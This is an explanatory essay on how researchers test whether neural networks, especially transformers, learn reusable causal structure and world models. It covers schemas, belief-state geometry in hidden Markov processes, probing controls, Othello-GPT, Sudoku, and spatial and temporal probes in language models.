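# Do neural networks learn reusable causal structure for interpreting new inputs, and how is this tested?

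## What it means for a network to learn and reuse causal structure

Neural networks learn from examples. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces little more than a large collection of associations between words, or also an internal representation of cause and effect in the world that the network can apply to inputs unlike any in its training data. Research on reusable causal structure tries to determine which.

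People do something of the second kind when they read a sentence like "The high jumper went over the bar and injured his neck." *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* (Zwaan, 2015) discusses a similar case. A reader with no experience of sport can tell from the words alone that the man got hurt jumping over a bar, but a reader who has watched the event knows that high jumpers go over backwards, and infers that this one landed on his neck. The sentence doesn't mention a landing, so the reader supplies the causal link between the jump and the injury. A network that did the same would need a stored representation of how jumps, landings and injuries depend on one another, and a way to apply it to the sentence.

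### Schemas and situation models

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of filling-in as early as 1932. He asked participants to recall "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that was foreign to them. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (2026) recounts that participants changed the order of events, dropped what did not fit and added causal connections they felt were missing. Bartlett used the word "schema" for the expectations behind these changes. *To update or to create?* (2024) describes a schema as a framework of knowledge, drawn from repeated experience, that speeds up the handling of new information. For example, an academic knows roughly how a research talk will go.

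Later experiments kept the text fixed and varied the reader. In *Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse*, Anderson, Reynolds and colleagues (1976) gave 30 physical education students and 30 music education students a passage that could describe either a wrestling match or a prison break. The physical education students usually read it as wrestling and the music students as a prison break. According to *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981), most of them did not notice a second interpretation, although more readers did in the replications. The design carries over to networks fairly well, because if two networks interpret the same input differently, the difference must come from how they were built or what they learned in training.

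From the 1970s, psychologists also distinguished a reader's representation of the text from the "situation model", which represents the situation the text describes. In Zwaan's account, readers link events in this model by time, place, causation, motivation, and the people and objects involved, so causal structure is only one part of the model. In 1986, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues applied the idea of a schema to neural networks in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*. They looked for schemas in the behaviour of a whole network, where no single unit represents "restaurant" or "birthday party".

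### How a transformer processes text

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Most current language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or, in artificial tasks, an arbitrary symbol such as a move in a game.

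The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a further step transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running total at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the current position into a probability for every possible next token.

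Next-token training scores a network only on how much probability it gave to the token that came next, with no separate labels for what caused what. If the network learns to represent causes, it does so because this helps it predict the next token.

### A graph with a hidden cause

Researchers call the mechanism that produced a network's training data the data-generating process. Its causal structure consists of which variables influence which others, and how. A causal graph draws this with arrows. In a small example, rain makes streets wet and also brings out umbrellas, so one arrow runs from rain to each of its effects, and no arrow connects the effects. The probability of any combination then splits into three factors:

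P(rain, street, umbrellas) = P(rain) × P(street | rain) × P(umbrellas | rain)

Suppose rain causes both wet streets and umbrella use, it rains on half of all days, and each effect independently matches the weather 80% of the time. The two effects then agree on 68% of days (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50% if they were unrelated, so wet streets predict umbrellas. But hosing down the street doesn't make people use umbrellas, and once we know whether it rained, checking the street doesn't help us predict umbrella use. A network that had learned only the correlation would miss both facts.

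If the observer can see only the street and the passers-by, rain becomes a latent variable, one that has to be inferred. A wet street alone makes rain 80% likely, and seeing umbrellas as well raises that to about 94%. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained very small transformers on data from a graph of this shape. They argue that ordinary language poses a similar problem, because the next word may depend on something abstract, such as the topic, for which the earlier words give only indirect evidence.

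### Three senses of "causal"

Mohammadpour and Franke also separate three meanings of "causal" in this research. Within-model causality concerns the network's own computation, such as an attention step changing a number that then changes the output. Behind-data causality concerns processes outside the network, such as rain wetting streets, to the extent that the network represents them and they matter to what it does. Represented causality concerns text about causes, and whether a model handles a sentence like "rain makes streets wet" correctly, or as a person would.

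Stating a causal relation is easy to distinguish from using it. A model may repeat that rain makes streets wet because it has seen the sentence many times, yet not use the relation when it processes a report of a wet street. Causality within the model is harder to separate from causality behind the data, and Mohammadpour and Franke argue that some earlier experiments conflated the two. In those experiments, each token depended only on the token a fixed number of places before it. Attention between those two positions therefore matched the true causal graph by design, which made it look as if the model had discovered the graph. Mohammadpour and Franke shuffle the tokens in their own data so that a token's position no longer reveals its causal role.

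Reusable causal structure concerns cause and effect in the process that generated the data. Experimenters test for it by studying cause and effect inside the network, because changing a network's internals is the most direct way to see whether a representation affects the network's output.

### What counts as a world model

An internal representation of this sort is commonly called a "world model", but several fields use the term for different things. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, its meaning is fairly exact. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, split an agent into a large network that learns to predict the environment and a small controller that learns to act with its help. The world model is easy to locate because the designers built it as a separate part. A survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), reports that the term is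 also used for video generators, some of which do not model actions, and recommends distinguishing "predictive world models" from "generative world simulators". *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) measures a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible.

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks look for structure that the networks learned without anyone building it in. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines this structure as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the latent state of the data-generating process. *When do neural networks learn world models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) also starts from latent variables, and proves that under mild assumptions, networks with a built-in preference for simple functions recover those variables when they train on many tasks at once, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

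Whether a representation counts as a world model is partly a matter of degree. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using models of the solar system as examples. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell knew of little evidence at the time that language models had reached the simulator level.

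The most exact definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Let α be the process of observation that turns the world into the network's input, and let f₁ be the part of the network that turns this input into internal activations. A world model is then a simplified description of the world for which two functions exist: φ, which gives the description directly from the world, and g, which reads it off the activations. The two have to agree:

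φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both functions must be simple, and g is often linear, because a sufficiently complicated g could itself perform the computation being credited to the network. Their main example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. Here the world contains the reviewers and their feelings, φ is a human judgement of the reviewer's sentiment, and g reads the activation of a single neuron found to track that sentiment.

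Further conditions exclude trivial ways of satisfying the equation. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the description from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none could recover it from the output. A network trained to label sentiment, for example, fails the second condition for sentiment because its output already contains the label. A "causal" world model determines some aspect of the output, which is again within-model causality. A "local" one holds only for a restricted range of situations.

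The definition concerns what the network represents internally, so accurate predictions alone don't satisfy it. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. The definition also covers only the state of the world, not how actions change that state. A network could meet it for rain without representing any of rain's effects. Anyone who claims that a network has a world model should therefore specify whether they mean a model of the data-generating process's state or of its rules.

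### Encoded, used, reused, recruited

To say that a network has learned reusable causal structure is to make four claims at once, and they need separate tests.

The structure must be *encoded*, meaning that a researcher can read it from the network's activations. The standard test uses a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from those activations. A failed probe is evidence against encoding, but it isn't conclusive, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe. It also counts against the claim if the same kind of probe does equally well on the raw input. For example, Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear representation of geography and social relations, so a language model with geography in its activations may have learned less than it seems.

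The network must also use the structure. It could hold a perfect record of the weather in one part of its activations while its later layers read only another part. An intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, can reveal whether the network uses what it holds. When the review network's sentiment neuron was fixed at zero, the network wrote negative text, and at one it wrote positive text. If the text had not changed, the neuron would have looked like a by-product. That conclusion would be less certain for a transformer, because several layers may read and rewrite the same information in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may not be enough to change the output.

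*Reused* means that the network uses one representation in several contexts. Suppose a network handles rain well in both news reports and diaries. If editing the representation of rain found in news reports doesn't change how the network continues a diary, it has probably learned two separate solutions. By contrast, Chawla and colleagues found that in transformers trained on several variants of the board game Othello, an edit derived from one game worked nearly as well in another. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can expect to find in general-purpose systems.

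Finally, the network must have *recruited* the structure when the input was sparse or ambiguous, as the experienced reader does with the high jumper. It has failed to do so if it can be shown to contain the structure but answers as if it did not. Two recent studies report something close to this, which makes a wrong answer weak evidence that the structure is missing. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models form "largely inert" representations of a structure laid out in the prompt, which they struggle to apply later. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, whose errors had suggested an incoherent internal map. They found an accurate map inside it and traced most of the illegal turns to trouble representing its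 current position on that map.

### Rival explanations

A correct answer is also weak evidence, because a network can produce one without using causal structure. It may have memorised the case or a very similar one. Or it may rely on surface statistics. For example, "neck" is fairly likely to follow "injured his", so the network can produce it without representing a landing.

A network may instead have learned a rule of thumb that works only for the task at hand. Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training photographs. Another system seemed to play the video game Breakout skillfully, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. A language model can also simply repeat what is in the prompt if the prompt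 already states that the jumper landed on his neck, or contains a worked example of the same form.

These explanations do not exclude a world model, and a network may well combine them with one. Li and colleagues cite work on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, which represents the state of the board but still relies on various brittle heuristics when it predicts. An experimenter can hope to establish which mechanism accounts for the answers on a given kind of input. This requires a record of the training data, to rule out memorised cases, and enough knowledge of the data-generating process to find inputs on which surface statistics and the true structure lead to different predictions. Nobody has either in full for a model trained on much of the internet, so much of the best evidence comes from small artificial worlds.

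## Building a test world where the right answer is known

An experimenter who generates the training data with a small program can record the hidden state behind every symbol and check a probe's output against it. They can also use probability theory to calculate the best possible prediction from the same symbols, and so distinguish the network's mistakes from errors due to chance. Because the program produces every training sequence, they can hold back whichever cases the test needs.

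Most of these worlds are hidden Markov models, which have a handful of internal states. At each step, the model emits a symbol and moves to a state (perhaps the same one), with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The network receives only the symbols.

### What a perfect predictor has to remember

Much of a sequence's history makes no difference to what comes next. Suppose h and h′ are two histories of symbols. They belong to the same causal state if

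P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the smallest set of states that allows the best possible prediction, and that no other set of that size predicts as well. They use "causal" in a very weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another, so causal states don't necessarily show what would happen if someone intervened. It is often impossible to tell from data alone even which of two variables influences the other.

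A predictor that knows how the process works may still not know which state it is in. Its belief state, η, lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. For each symbol x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

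This is Bayes' rule. For each state the process could end in, the numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could have produced x and ended there. The division makes the probabilities add up to one again.

### The even process

The even process is a standard example with only two hidden states. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) uses it to study how an observer finds the hidden state. From state A, the process emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The runs of 1s between 0s therefore have even length, which gives the process its name.

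Over a long run the process spends two thirds of its time in A, so before any symbol arrives the observer should assign A a probability of 2/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The process may have been in A and moved to B (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), or it may have been in B and returned to A (1/3 × 1 = 1/3). These are equally likely, so the belief is now half A and half B, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. If the observer has seen "01" instead, the process was in A after the 0 and moved to B with the 1, so the next symbol is certain to be 1.

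| Symbols seen | P(A) | P(B) | P(next is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both "1" and "01" end in 1, but the correct predictions differ. A longer fixed window doesn't solve the problem, because a run of 1s can always be longer than the window. A perfect predictor needs to track only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even.

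Training rewards a network for keeping the information it needs for prediction, which may be coarser than the true causal variables. Travers and Crutchfield describe a ring of four hidden states in which the first and third always emit 1, while the second and fourth behave identically. A two-state process produces the same sequences, so training on them could not teach a network that there were four states. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) apply this idea to simulated worlds, using variants of Othello and a world of moving discs called Rayworld. They warn that the smallest summary sufficient for prediction may not match the simulator's own variables. If a probe fails to find one of those variables, the reason might be only that the network did not need it for prediction.

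Predicting a process can also require more memory than generating it. An observer of a process with three hidden states may form infinitely many beliefs about which state it is in, and a good predictor has to distinguish them.

### Looking for belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, were the first to find such beliefs inside a trained transformer. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, then emits the letter of the state it lands in with probability 0.85. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the process is in one particular state. The beliefs reached after all possible letter sequences form a fractal.

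They trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers in its residual stream to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. The regression's predictions reproduced the fractal. Because a flexible enough fit can find patterns in almost anything, they also fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs, and it remained accurate on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

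A network that represented only its own output would also pass the Mess3 test, because each belief gives a different set of next-letter probabilities. The same is true of the even process, where the probability of a 1 is always 1/2 + P(B)/2. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of 0.31.

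This is better evidence than the fractal that the network keeps information it will need only later. But the regression failed on each single layer and worked only on all the layers joined together, which gave it more numbers to fit. The activations were also not edited, so the experiment established that the network encoded the beliefs, but not whether it used them.

How a transformer could compute a belief is a puzzle in itself. Bayes' rule works through the symbols in order, each belief built from the one before, while attention takes in all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and found a workaround. Attention adds up a separate correction for each letter, as if the other letters had not appeared:

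P(state) + the sum, over the letters so far, of [P(state | that letter alone) − P(state)]

The rest of the layer then bends this rough answer into something close to the exact belief.

The theory also predicts how quickly a letter's influence should fade. Let x be the chance of moving to each of the other two states. The process stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x, so the gap in probability between the old state and either of the others is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. At x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, and about 17% of the influence is left after three steps. The networks' attention weights faded at roughly this rate.

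When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a letter should count as evidence for a state at one distance and against it at the next. Because attention weights can't be negative, a network with a single attention head (one set of attention weights) should do poorly, while a network with two should succeed by using one head to subtract. Piotrowski and colleagues found both results, which is persuasive because the theory accounts for a failure as well as a success. However, at the first two positions, the vectors for the letters point the opposite way from the prediction, and the researchers don't know why.

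Realistic data would involve many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 433, so nothing about a token showed that it had five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking a separate belief about each process takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 11. It had only 120 dimensions available, too few to track every combination, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

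They then added noise, so that keeping a separate belief about each part no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still learned the compact form first and used more dimensions later, mainly when the noise was strong. This suggests a bias toward representing the parts separately, which ought to help with reuse, although the experiment didn't test reuse. It also has the same weakness as Mess3, since the belief about each part corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next output.

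In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the network uses its beliefs. They trained transformers on two processes that respond to each other, and linear probes recovered the belief about each with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's belief about one process with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The same method did not work well on some other processes.

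### Choosing what to withhold

The networks in these experiments mostly faced sequences like those they had trained on. There are only 59,049 possible sequences of length ten using three letters, and the first Mess3 network trained on far more sequences than that, so it had probably seen most of them. Mohammadpour and Franke raise this objection to the belief-state studies. They add that a theory of ideal prediction cannot show how a network would handle unfamiliar inputs, because a network could predict its training data perfectly and still do anything in a state it had never encountered.

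Withholding sequences at random helps little, since the training data will usually contain similar ones, so it is better to withhold a whole kind of inference. Mohammadpour and Franke built three contexts with the same causal graph, a common cause with two effects, but gave each context its own six symbols and strength of connection (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). In one context they never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects, and they hid the cause from attention in those cases so that it could not leak in by another route. The network still saw every symbol of the held-out context and practised combining two effects in the other contexts, but it had no practice at combining these particular symbols.

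The experimenter still knows the right answer for the withheld cases. Two effects that agree make the matching cause more likely, as wet streets and umbrellas together did for rain, and two that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke also varied which context they held out and trained 15 networks for each choice, 45 in all, which guards against a result that depends on one lucky run or one easy context.

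Withholding cases deals with memorisation, but a network can still pass the test by using a shortcut. For example, a rule for the even process that reads only the last eight symbols is exactly right whenever at least one of them is a 0, and all eight are 1s only about 6% of the time. On random test sequences, a network using this rule would look almost perfect and be hard to distinguish from one that tracks whether the current run of 1s is odd or even. Testing on long runs of 1s after a 0 would separate them.

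### From small models to large ones

The first belief-state experiment used processes with three to five hidden states. A full belief state for natural language, or even for a board game, would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a large model would have to compress it, for example by representing separate beliefs about separate parts of the process.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief-like triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and looked for groups of features arranged in these shapes. Thirteen groups qualified. In five of them, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any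 single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. By the reported p-values, none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

With only three random groups for comparison, all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the real ones. When Levinson steered the model towards different corners of the shapes, most real groups did no better than the random ones. He calls the evidence preliminary. The main obstacle is that nobody can say what the correct belief is for a passage of web text, a problem that small worlds remove.

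Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead tested existing large models on artificial data. They gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. Of the 40 hidden Markov models, 30 were new designs and so unlikely to appear in the training data. The language models had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs about the current state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

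Those figures make the models look somewhat better than they are, because probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with little or no such structure. Comparisons with next-letter probabilities are more informative. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than those probabilities could explain. In Mess3 they contained no more, which is what the theory predicts. Replacing the belief at the end of the prompt also moved the model's next-letter prediction towards the one the new belief implied.

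The belief-state results carry over to large models, at least on processes that Balcells and colleagues chose partly because the models predict them well. The models predicted less accurately than their activations allowed. The main model they report on typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, although probes could extract better predictions from its middle layers. It is still unclear whether the part of the belief that makes no difference to the next letter affects the letters after it.

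## Reading structure out of a network with probes

The regressions that recovered belief states from transformers are examples of probes, and most probing experiments follow the same steps. The researcher runs a trained network on many inputs and saves its activations at a chosen layer, along with the true value of the variable they are looking for. They fit a probe to part of this data, without changing the network's weights, and test it on the rest. Setting aside whole sequences for testing is safer than setting aside scattered positions, because neighbouring positions in a game have almost the same board. The researcher then repeats the procedure at every layer to see where the variable becomes readable.

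If the variable has several categories, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, W contains one row of weights per category, and b is a list of constants. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each row of W is a direction, and a category's score rises as the activations move further in its direction. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

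A linear probe can only multiply a network's activations by weights and add them up. A small nonlinear probe has an extra layer in the middle, so it can also combine conditions, for example by detecting that exactly one of two things is true. It can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

### Othello-GPT

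In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Each token named a square, and the data contained no description of the board or the discs' colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second network trained without any games starting with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, did almost as well (0.02%).

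The board makes a good target for a probe, because a short program can work it out from the moves. For each square, Li and colleagues trained probes to choose between black, white and empty. These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 140,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
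| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Just over half of all squares are empty on average, so a probe that detected which squares were occupied but assigned their colours at random would be wrong about 24% of the time. The linear probes had therefore recovered very little information about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when checked against that board's legal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

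*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. The relative labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. The earlier linear probe failed because whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two in the way required. The nonlinear probe could, so it was computing part of the answer itself. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

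Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, objected that probes can exploit spurious correlations and reveal little about how a network organizes its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence than the earlier probes. This seems doubtful, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Two models could also be similar because both encode the latest moves or the stage of the game.

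### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

Since a probe is itself a trained model, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. Suppose a network reads diaries, and a probe predicts from the network's activations at each word whether it was raining that day. Every word is associated with either rainy or dry days: 90% of the uses of "umbrella" are on rainy days, 90% of the uses of "picnic" are on dry days, and so on. The probe scores 92% on new entries.

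The researcher can first fit the same kind of probe to the raw input, which is just the word's identity. This probe learns each word's usual weather and scores 90%, so the network accounts for only two of the 92 points. A probe on an untrained network also scores about 90%. The network's random weights contain nothing about weather, but different words still produce different activations, so the probe can tell the words apart.

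Random labels test how much the probe can memorise. The researcher tosses a coin for each word in the vocabulary, labels every occurrence of the word with the result, and retrains the probe. Because the labels are unrelated to the weather, the probe can predict them only by memorising words. If it scores 100%, memorisation could also explain its 92% on the real task. If it scores 55%, it can memorise little, and most of the 92% must come from something that the activations for different words have in common.

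Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, and called the gap between the probe's scores on real and random labels "selectivity".

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
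| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes predicted the real part-of-speech tags about equally well, but the nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Probes scored only slightly higher on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network. However, memorising words was harder from the second layer, so the 96.6% score there is better evidence that the layer represents parts of speech.

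*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the test's random labels make the task trivial and unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing two probes on the same activations than for comparing two networks.

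A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes can separate successful from failed hidden states. A probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

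For Othello, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a demanding control from the raw input. It uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out which discs flipped. This "floor" is already 80% accurate for black and white, so the linear probe's 74% is no evidence that the network tracks the board. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 98.6%. Garg expresses the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

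(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%. With unrounded figures, the share is 92%. The control leaves out only the effects of flipping, so the network must have worked out most of them. A control that approximated the flips would set a higher floor.

### Structure beyond single squares

Separate probes for each square can't show whether the network represents the squares in a common format. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted one probe to Othello-GPT's whole board. It has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), which all the squares share. The probe turns the activations into a matrix B and scores each combination of square and label as

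score = rᵀBf

This probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, while separate linear probes use 98,304. Most of the saving is automatic, because the three probabilities for each square add up to one and so need only two numbers. That alone would reduce the separate probes to 65,536 parameters. The square vectors also form a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible. This may mean that the network represents the board's layout, but Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled grid even in probes of an untrained network.

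Sudoku gives a clearer case of a network organising information around the rules. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each puzzle was written as a list of clues followed by the steps a solving program took, including its failed guesses. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

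The researchers probed the Sudoku network after it had read the clues but before it placed a digit. Linear probes for the digit in each cell were at most 80% accurate. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit already appeared in a row, column or box were always right, for all 243 combinations of a digit with a row, column or box. Probes for which digits could still go in a cell were also always right in those layers. This makes sense because a digit can go in an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box.

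The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because each clue token names a cell and a digit, so a linear probe given a plain list of the clues could recover both the cells and the groups exactly. It is more informative that the facts about groups, which Sudoku's rules depend on, remained easy to read, while some of the detail about individual cells did not. This may be partly because the residual stream has 576 numbers, which is enough for the 243 facts about groups but fewer than the 729 possible placements.

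To test whether the network uses this structure, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the activations so that the digit it was about to place seemed to be already present in that cell's row, column and box. The network's top prediction changed in about 99% of 300 cases, but it changed almost as often when the edit was made at the earliest layer, where probes can't yet read the structure reliably. The original digit's score is better evidence, because it fell by about 25 in the middle layers and only 14 at the earliest one.

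All these probes test for the state of a game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tests for its rules, using Othello games that contain illegal moves. Linear probes on Othello-GPT separated legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished between playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. A raw-input control would be useful here too, because a move onto an occupied square shows up as a repeated token, which a probe could detect without any information about Othello's rules. The paper leaves causal tests to future work.

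### Space, time and relations in language models

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2, an open language model. Garg compared their scores with what a simple model could predict from the spelling of the names, using groups of two to four letters. The figures are R² values:

| Places | Spelling alone | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
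|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Spelling can't explain the results for the world and the United States. For New York, the smaller model does worse than spelling and the larger one is within the margin of error, so there is no good evidence that either model has a map of the city.

Even the world-scale results don't necessarily show that the model has a map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear near a given word and don't change with context. Probes could decode much of the same information about place and time from these vectors. Where the researchers could examine the language models' advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. The models improved less on the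 order within each country or century, which is what a map or timeline would provide. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation, which is that regular patterns in which words occur together can themselves produce curved timelines and map-like sheets, in simple word vectors as well as in large models.

The geometry can still matter despite these results. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a probe to find curved representations of time and space in Llama-2-7B, then steered the model with them. A model can rely on structure it learned from word statistics, but the word-vector comparison makes it harder to argue that the model has also learned how places are laid out in the world.

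Withholding places from training is a more direct test. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Airbnb listings to fine-tune three open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and kept whole regions out of the training data. Models given coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of familiar locations, but those given a continuous encoding of position did better in the withheld regions. Probes detected signs of spatial organisation inside the models, though some of it may have come from the input, because the continuous encoding is designed to preserve spatial relationships.

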